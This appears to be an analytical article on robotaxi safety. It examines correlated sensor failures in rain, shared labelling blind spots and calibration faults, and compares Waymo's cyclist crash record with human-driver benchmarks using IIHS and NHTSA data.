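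They also expect a badly affected subsystem to make the car drive defensively, so that a sudden stop would happen at low speed. That works if the subsystem detects how poor its sensor data is. But if a raindrop on a camera hides a cyclist, the subsystem may still report a clear road with full confidence.

### Putting a number on dependence

The simplest common-cause model in safety engineering is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that defeat all the components, and that the rest are independent. For three components with the same failure probability p:

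P(all fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]³

If p is 0.05, three independent sensors all fail with probability 0.000125. A β of 1% raises this to 0.0006, and a β of 10% raises it to 0.0051, or 41 times the independent figure. Adding a fourth sensor would barely help, because the probability of a shared failure, βp, stays the same however many sensors the car has.

Engineers often estimate β from a checklist of questions, such as whether components share a power supply or a maintenance crew. This method suits pumps and relays better than perception systems. A β that is right for a dry street could be far too low in heavy rain, and a single number can't represent a cause that makes the camera and lidar fail but not the radar.

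#### Tiny correlations with large effects

Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, studied the problem using a correlation coefficient ρ between the sensors' errors. For rare errors, ρ is approximately the chance that a second sensor is wrong when the first one is. They name strong rain gusts and objects with low reflectivity as possible causes of shared errors. Audi funded and took part in this research, according to TUM ERA Group's *Reliability assessment of environment perception sensors*.

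Their calculation uses three identical hypothetical sensors, each with one safety-relevant error per ten million hours, and a majority vote every 0.05 seconds. If the errors were independent, the vote would fail about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ times an hour. A correlation of 0.00001 between the errors raises this rate to 3 × 10⁻¹², about seven million times as high.

The jump is so large because the correlation makes the second sensor far more likely to be wrong when the first one is. Each sensor is wrong in roughly one cycle in 700 billion. If the errors are independent, the second sensor's chance of being wrong is the same even when the first one is wrong. With the correlation, that chance rises to one in 100,000. Both sensors are still wrong together extremely rarely, so the result matters mainly to anyone who wants to prove a car safe with little testing.

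Berk and colleagues worked this out too. They set the target for the whole system at one error per ten million hours and calculated how long engineers must test a sensor, without a single error, to be 95% sure of meeting it:

| Correlation between sensors | Error-free test driving |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 hours |
| 1 | 19.2 million hours |

These results are for a simplified system, and Berk and colleagues expect modern fusion software to do better than a majority vote. They also count sensors as redundant only if the sensors measure the same thing. If a car needs its camera to recognise a bicycle and its radar to locate the bicycle, losing either sensor is enough to cause an error, so the car has less redundancy than one would expect from its number of sensors.

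Weather alone can produce far larger correlations than those in the table. In the example at the start of this section, camera and lidar misses are independent within clear weather and within heavy rain, but over the year they have a correlation of about 0.04.

#### Proving that errors are independent

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, raise the most serious objection to the savings in test driving. For two subsystems that each fail with a small probability p, they derive:

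P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

The saving depends on the p² term, so ρ has to be about as small as p. If p is one in 100,000, a correlation of 0.01 makes the first term a thousand times as large as the second, which corresponds to a c of about 1,000 in Mobileye's notation. The same correlation weakens the bound more as the subsystems improve, so c is not a fixed property of the sensors.

Engineers would also need data to show that the correlation is small enough. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, a target of one failure in a billion requires roughly three to fourteen billion paired observations, even if the true correlation is zero. Testing the whole system directly would take about as much data. At the correlations in their experiments, Gottschalk and colleagues expect redundancy to reduce the amount of test data about tenfold at most.

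Separate sensing systems are still useful. A tenfold saving is worth having, and there are good physical reasons to expect a radar and a camera to fail on different occasions. But "tens of thousands of hours" is enough only if one accepts, based on such reasons, that Mobileye's subsystems fail nearly independently.

### Blind spots from shared labels

Detectors for different sensors can make the same mistakes if they learned from the same labels. Suppose a person labels a training scene by drawing boxes on the camera image, and software transfers the boxes to the matching lidar and radar data. If the labeller overlooks a cyclist in a grey cape, all three networks learn from that scene to treat her as background. An automatic labeller can repeat this kind of omission thousands of times.

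Missing examples have a similar effect. If the recordings contain no cargo bikes, they contain none for any of the sensors.

Take the clear-weather sensors from the first table and suppose that one cyclist in 50 is of a kind the labels nearly always omit. Each detector misses 60% of these cyclists, so all three miss 0.6³, or about 22% of them:

0.98 × 0.0002 + 0.02 × 0.216 = 0.0045

That is 13 times what the company would get by multiplying the three average miss rates. About 96% of the misses involve the unusual 2% of cyclists, and both figures assume no rain.

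Gottschalk and colleagues tested how strongly neural networks share mistakes. Pairs of networks trained to classify small images had error correlations of 0.71 to 0.74 when they used the same training data, and 0.57 to 0.66 when each network had its own half of the data. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference.

The networks made few errors on the images they classified most confidently, but those errors fell on almost exactly the same images. Uncertainty scores would therefore be a poor warning of shared errors. The researchers also tried penalising two networks for making the same mistakes. A mild penalty improved their joint accuracy by almost one percentage point, but a strong one reduced their average accuracy from over 91% to about 72%.

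To imitate different sensors, Gottschalk and colleagues showed five networks the same three-dimensional digit from different angles. The correlation between the networks' errors fell to about 0.25. At least three of the five networks were right 82% of the time, compared with the 90% expected if their errors were independent. Gottschalk and colleagues present these results as preliminary because handwritten digits differ greatly from cyclists in traffic, and two views of a digit differ much less than camera and radar data.

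The nuScenes results from Cao and colleagues are closer to the situation in a real car. Their camera and lidar detectors tended to miss the same bicycles, with a correlation of about 0.31 between the misses. Distance probably accounts for some of that correlation, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of shared labels alone.

One remedy is to add a detector that doesn't learn from labels, so a labeller's omission can't affect it. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines a group of learned perception models, whose outputs go to a voter, with a separate fallback path of conventional, rule-based software. In heavy rain, the fallback still depends on sensors that may receive too little signal from the cyclist, so it can fail along with the learned models.

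### Faults between the sensor and the brakes

Some shared causes of failure, such as calibration faults, are unrelated to how well the sensors or detectors work. Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion software often assumes that the measurements agree with one another. A calibration fault breaks this assumption while every sensor still appears to be working.

Suppose a knock turns the lidar by one degree. It now places a cyclist 40 metres away about 70 centimetres to one side, which is more than her width. The camera and lidar both detect her, but the fusion software may treat the detections as two different objects, so that neither confirms the other. Changing the weight given to each sensor doesn't help, because the error is in how the sensors are aligned with each other.

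Timing faults have a similar effect. If the software receives a frozen or delayed camera frame, it may combine an old image with a new lidar scan. At 50 km/h, the car moves 2.8 metres during a delay of 200 milliseconds.

A system that votes on sensor results can have a single point of failure. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022) describes a basic design in which three microcontrollers process data from different sensors and a fourth compares their results by voting. The fourth repeats the vote before passing on the result, to guard against calculation errors. But all four are on one electronic control unit, so a fault that disables the unit stops both the processing and the voting.

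### Where the network comes in

The product of miss rates shouldn't include a network connection as a fourth sensor, because a remote worker takes seconds to answer and a car can't request help with a cyclist it hasn't detected. Even when the car does request help, the worker sees the street through the same wet camera.

The network affects the risk before and after those few seconds. A late weather alert leaves cars in the rain for longer, so they meet more cyclists. Suppose a fleet of 200 cars receives an alert ten minutes late and each car meets one cyclist in that time. Using the invented miss rates, including the shared cause in heavy rain, the expected number of cyclists missed by all three sensors is:

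- Clear weather: 200 × 0.0002 = 0.04
- Heavy rain: 200 × 0.029 = 5.8

The same ten-minute delay is harmless on dry days but dangerous in heavy rain. Most of the missed cyclists would probably not be hit, since many ride to one side of the car's path. But an engineer who tested the alert system on dry days would have seriously underestimated how dangerous the delay is in rain.

When help is slow after a stop or a collision, the robotaxi stays in the road longer. If a vehicle approaches every ten seconds and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to stop, the risk that one hits the robotaxi is 1.8% over a three-minute wait and 8.6% over a fifteen-minute wait. Heavy rain makes each approaching driver more likely to fail to stop and can also lengthen the queue for remote help.

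### One cyclist in the rain

The following invented scenario shows how sensor, software and network failures could combine on a single evening. It uses the detection ranges and braking assumptions from earlier sections.

A robotaxi is carrying a passenger along a city street at 50 km/h when the rain passes the fleet's limit. The operator sends a command to pull over, but the local network is congested and the command arrives four minutes late, so the car keeps driving when it would otherwise have parked. The car's own checks don't stop it either, because the wet patch on its camera is too small to count as a blockage.

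A cyclist in a soaked dark jacket is standing in the lane ahead, waiting to pass a parked van. The drop on the lens smears her into the background, and the radar merges her echo with the van's. The lidar is an older model that can detect her dry jacket at 40 metres but the soaked one at only 25. With the usual half-second response, the result depends on both the detection range and the road:

| First detected at | Dry road | Wet road |
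|---|---|---|
| 40 m | Stops 19 m short | Stops 9 m short |
| 25 m | Stops 4 m short | Hits her at 25 km/h |

The shorter detection range or the wet road alone would have been survivable, but together they use up the car's stopping margin, most of it lost to the shorter range. If the fusion software also waits three more scans for a second sensor to agree, the car hits her at about 33 km/h. The car could have stopped if it had estimated its detection range correctly and slowed to 44 km/h beforehand.

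The car stays in the lane after the collision and requests help. Many other cars in the fleet have also stopped in the storm, so nobody answers for several minutes. The passenger calls an ambulance, but the cyclist is lying on a dark, wet road with traffic approaching from behind. A remote operator who answered faster could have warned the emergency services sooner or reported the car's hazard lights and position to them, but could not have prevented the impact.

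An investigator would find a late detection in the car's record and could fairly classify the crash as a perception failure. But fixing only the detector would not correct the late command, the excessive speed or the queue.

### Figures that would settle the matter

No robotaxi company appears to have published how often all of a car's sensors miss the same cyclist, at any rain rate. There are also no public figures for the correlation between the sensors' misses in heavy rain, or for the share of misses that comes from common causes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give reasons for assuming that c is small, but they don't give a measured value. Operators also haven't published how late their weather alerts reach the cars, or how long cars wait for remote help during storms.

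Outsiders can't easily estimate sensor reliability. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, estimated it from Waymo's public dataset by reducing each sensor's list of objects to a map of occupied and empty places. Some settings gave estimates close to the true values, but the estimates were not robust to changes in those settings. Without a separate check on what was there, outsiders can't distinguish an empty road from one with a cyclist whom every sensor missed.

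A company with its own recordings could replace most of the invented probabilities in this section with estimates from real drives. People could review a sample of rainy drives, mark every cyclist, and record which of the three sensors detected each one in time. For each band of rain rate, the company could then count how often each of the eight possible combinations occurred, from all three sensors to none, and report how many different cyclists the counts included.

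## What crash records show about rain and cyclists

Crash records measure harm to cyclists rather than how well robotaxis detect them, because a robotaxi that fails to detect a cyclist usually passes without hitting her, and it can also hit a cyclist it has detected. In the United States, most of these records come from reports that NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to file since 2021 for cars with automated driving systems.

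### Waymo compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 56 fewer crashes that injured a cyclist than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 86%. That implies about 65 expected crashes and nine actual ones. By the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, nine crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 4.1 to 17.1. If the benchmark of 65 is right, the reduction would be between 74% and 94%.

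An earlier edition, covering 220.6 million miles to the end of March, also listed nine such crashes, against 56 expected, so apparently none occurred in the spring quarter. At the earlier rate there would have been about two, with about a 13% chance of none, so the change in the reduction from 84% to 86% means little.

Waymo bases its benchmark on police-reported crashes and traffic counts from the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It raises the injury figures because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) already found a statistically significant reduction in cyclist injury crashes at 56.7 million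 miles.

#### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, got a less flattering result for cyclists. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint, read the federal crash narratives and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, including doubtful cases. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers, but slightly more with cyclists:

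| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021 to 2024 | To June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Crashes counted | Possibly police-reportable, any severity | Any reported injury |
| Waymo crashes with cyclists | 3 | 9 |
| Expected from human drivers | 2.5 | 65 |
| Ratio (95% interval) | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) | 0.14 (0.06–0.26) |

The IIHS ratio is based on three crashes. One fewer crash would have made it 0.79 and one more would have made it 1.59, so the result is consistent with either a large reduction or a large increase.

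Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.24 cyclist-injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS rate for police-reported cyclist crashes is 0.05. Without its correction for unreported injuries, Waymo's figure is still 0.16. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from location. Teoh and colleagues pooled whole urban areas, including suburbs, and the San Francisco region supplied 12% of the human miles but 32% of Waymo's. If cyclist crashes are more common per mile there than in Phoenix or Los Angeles, the pooled rate is too low for the streets Waymo uses.

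The estimated reduction depends heavily on the benchmark. At the IIHS rate, about 14 cyclist crashes would be expected over 271.3 million miles, compared with 65 under Waymo's benchmark. Waymo's nine crashes would then be a reduction of about a third, with an interval from 70% fewer to 25% more. Waymo's benchmark better matches where its cars drive, so a substantial reduction is likely, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 86%.

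#### Is the average driver the right comparison?

Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) mainly objects that the human safety bar is too low. Teoh and colleagues concede that the human average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating it doesn't make a robotaxi "safe". But the comparison does show whether replacing average driving with Waymo's would reduce crashes. IIHS president David Harkey says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the results show an advantage "on a limited scale".

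Another common criticism, that empty cars lower the number of people who can be injured, has less force for cyclists, who are just as exposed when hit by an empty car as by an occupied one. The exception is an opening door, which requires a passenger. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in injury shares between automated and human-driven crashes.

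### Counting collisions in the federal reports

Counting the reports themselves is harder than it looks, because companies file updates and more than one company may report the same crash. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 incidents. After they removed those off public roads, those with a person driving and those that weren't really crashes, 736 remained with enough information to assess. Twenty of these involved a cyclist:

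| Crashes with cyclists, all companies | Number |
|---|---|
| Probably too minor to report to the police | 15 |
| Possibly police-reportable, Waymo driverless | 3 |
| Possibly police-reportable, Cruise driverless | 1 |
| Possibly police-reportable, not recorded as driverless | 1 |

The 20 include supervised test cars. A safety driver can prevent a collision that the software would have caused, or cause one by taking over badly, so a total that combines supervised and driverless crashes doesn't accurately describe either group. The two are also hard to separate because companies record driverless cars differently. Waymo enters "none" as the operator, while Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, entered a remote operator. In Jang's data for 2021 to 2024, selecting only "none" yields 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

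The Standing General Order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so crash rates can't be calculated from these records alone. Five cyclist crashes would be a poor record over one million miles but a very good one over a hundred million. Waymo is the only company that publishes enough mileage data for these comparisons.

An older comparison has the same shortage. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) analyzed supervised and driverless cars in San Francisco separately. It found no dramatic difference between human drivers, supervised cars and Cruise's driverless service in their rates of crashes with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. But the driverless service had covered only about a quarter of a million miles, so one crash more or less would have changed its rate by about four per million miles.

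#### What the narratives leave out

Crash reports usually give the cause in a narrative that the company writes. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all of these narratives, and some companies blacked out the whole text. Jang compared the narratives with the separate coded fields on the same forms. In 512 crashes, the form named a police agency. For 237 of those, the narrative gave no sign of police involvement and Jang's language model classed it as not reportable.

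The wording of operators' narratives may also shift the apparent blame. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact areas indicated that the automated car had struck the other party. Using only the narratives, the language model identified the automated car as the striking party in seven of those crashes. Jang attributes this to the operators' framing. A count of cyclist crashes by cause would have the same problem if it relied on narratives alone.

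NHTSA also changed its reporting rules from 16 June 2025, raising the threshold for minor crashes closer to that of police reporting. Release notes from Waymo (2025) list separate federal files for the two versions of the rules. A fall in reported minor collisions after that date may only reflect the higher threshold. Injury crashes, which Waymo's comparison uses, remain reportable.

Near misses don't appear in any of these totals. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found close calls between Waymo's cars and cyclists. Engineers could learn a lot from these close calls because they are far more common than collisions and may have the same causes.

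### Crashes in the rain

Only two of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS comparison (3.1%) happened on a wet road, compared with 4.9% of human drivers' crashes. With so few crashes, Waymo's true share could be from about 0.4% to 11%. A road may also be wet from a light shower that ended an hour earlier. If wet roads and cyclists were unrelated, 64 crashes would include, on average, about 0.1 crashes involving both a wet road and a cyclist.

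The best-known study of the question appears to favour automated cars. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched each of 548 Californian crashes of cars with automated driving systems to five crashes of human-driven cars at the same or a similar location, controlling for day of the week and time of day. The estimated odds of rain were about a third as high in the automated group as in the human-driven group (odds ratio 0.335, 95% interval 0.195 to 0.577).

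Abdel-Aty and Ding interpret this as a lower likelihood of an automated crash in rain. However, every case in the study is a crash, so the ratio mixes risk with exposure:

odds ratio = (relative risk in rain, automated ÷ human) × (wet-to-dry miles, automated ÷ human)

"Relative risk in rain" here means the crash rate per mile in rain divided by the rate in dry weather. Suppose rain affects both groups equally, so the first factor is 1. If human drivers cover 6% of their miles in rain and the automated cars only 2%, the second factor is (2/98) ÷ (6/94) = 0.32. That is almost exactly the published result, with no difference in safety. Test fleets could easily have avoided rain to this extent, but the study doesn't give the mileage by weather needed to check.

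The cases also include cars that a person was driving. In the wider dataset, 72% of the cars equipped with automation that hit another vehicle from behind were in manual mode. Abdel-Aty and Ding's explanation for the rain result is also doubtful. They contrast radar's range of over 150 metres with a human range of about 10 metres in fog or rain. The 10-metre figure may be right for very dense fog but not for ordinary rain.

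Figures in the same paper imply that cars with automated driving systems had about 4.5% of their crashes in rain, close to the 5% for human drivers. The share for all automated vehicles was higher, at 11%, because almost half of them only had driver assistance. Those vehicles' share of crashes in rain was 13.65 percentage points higher than that of cars with automated driving systems.

#### Newer studies

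Jang used federal reports up to August 2026, but the national sample of human crashes used for comparison ends in 2024. The analysis compares crash types, again without accounting for mileage. In rear-end crashes that met an objective test of severity, automated cars struck another vehicle about 0.12 times for each time they were struck, compared with once for human drivers. This supports the view that the cars brake reliably for vehicles ahead, but it is only indirect evidence about cyclists, who are much harder to detect, and it doesn't isolate the effect of rain.

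*SAVeD* (2025), a collection of crash and near-miss videos from social media, is closer to the subject but covers cars with driver assistance, not robotaxis. These cars were more often at fault in bad conditions, and most often when rain, slippery roads and unlit darkness combined. The pattern can't be applied to robotaxis because people choose which videos to post and a driver shared control of these cars. It is consistent with the idea that rain and darkness do more harm together.

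#### Fleets that stop in storms

Robotaxi companies now pause service before some storms, which removes the hardest driving hours from their records. Suppose a fleet is as safe as human drivers in all weather, and the crash rate doubles in heavy rain, which accounts for 3% of human miles. If the fleet parks whenever it rains heavily, its overall crash rate will be about 3% lower than the human rate.

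If a robotaxi fleet never drove in heavy rain, it would have no crashes there, while human drivers would have about 6% of theirs. That difference is far too small to explain Waymo's overall advantage, but someone comparing only the crash records could conclude that the cars handle heavy rain perfectly.

Waymo's benchmark doesn't solve this. The company says matching locations accounts for many driving conditions but not all, and the human mileage it uses comes as annual averages, which can't be divided into rainy and dry hours.

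### San Francisco, 6 February 2024

"Failed to detect" explains little about the best-known collision between a Waymo robotaxi and a cyclist. Waymo told reporters that its car had stopped at a four-way junction in San Francisco and let a large oncoming truck pass. The car then moved off, and a cyclist who had been following the truck turned across the car's path. The car braked hard once the cyclist was fully in view, but hit them. Waymo said the cyclist reported only minor scratches.

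If this account is right, the truck blocked the car's view, and more training data would not have helped the sensors detect the cyclist through it. The car may also have had too little time to stop once the cyclist emerged. If the car was moving at 10 mph and the cyclist emerged four metres from its path at 18 km/h, the cyclist would have reached the path in 0.8 seconds, while the car would have needed about 1.1 seconds to stop, including a half-second response.

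The planner could still have done better by treating the space behind the truck as unknown and waiting, although an attentive human driver might have made the same mistake.

Waymo also did not specify when the cyclist first became partly visible. A detector might have missed a wheel or a shoulder at the edge of the truck, possibly in part because the training data had too few partly hidden cyclists. Waymo has not published the car's internal record, which could show whether this happened. Nothing in its account suggests that rain contributed.

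### Doors, bike lanes and other companies

A later injury in San Francisco had a different cause. A passenger in a Waymo stopped in a bike lane opened the rear door into a cyclist, throwing her against a second Waymo that was also blocking the lane. She was seriously hurt and sued the company, according to *Waymo advierte a los ciclistas*, a post on the Spanish link-sharing site Menéame. The post is a second-hand summary of one side's account. It also relays cyclists' claim that Waymo told them its cars are programmed to enter bike lanes to pick up and drop off passengers.

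According to that account, better forward detection would not have prevented the injury. The car might have detected the cyclist and still stopped in the wrong place or failed to warn its passenger. Rain on the side and rear sensors could add to the danger.

Such crashes can also be hard to count. To match police data, Waymo's comparison leaves out cars legally parked at the kerb, so it may exclude crashes involving their opened doors. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as a cyclist falling while swerving around it.

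The IIHS data are weak evidence that automated cars fairly often contribute to cyclist crashes without striking the cyclist. In the five possibly police-reportable cyclist crashes, the automated car was the striking vehicle only once, but Teoh and colleagues judged it the primary or possible primary contributor in three. They made the same judgement in 14% of crashes of all types. Five crashes are too few for a reliable percentage, and they include Cruise's driverless crash and the crash not recorded as driverless. Teoh and colleagues don't describe individual cases, so the causes of these two remain unknown.

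### How many miles would settle the question

The crash records are good evidence that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than the average human driver on the streets and in the weather where they have operated. There is hardly any evidence on whether this is also true of crashes with cyclists in heavy rain.

Waymo doesn't publish how many of its 271.3 million miles were in heavy rain. If the share were 1%, which is a guess, that would be 2.7 million miles. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers would have had about 0.65 crashes that injured a cyclist over that distance, assuming rain doesn't change the rate. Even if Waymo had injured no cyclists in those miles, its true rate could still be more than four times the human rate at 95% confidence.

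To show that its cyclist injury rate in heavy rain is no higher than that of human drivers, Waymo would need to drive about 12.5 million miles in such rain without a cyclist injury. If heavy rain makes up 1% of its miles, that would take 1.25 billion miles of driving overall. If service pauses cut that share to 0.25%, it would take five billion.
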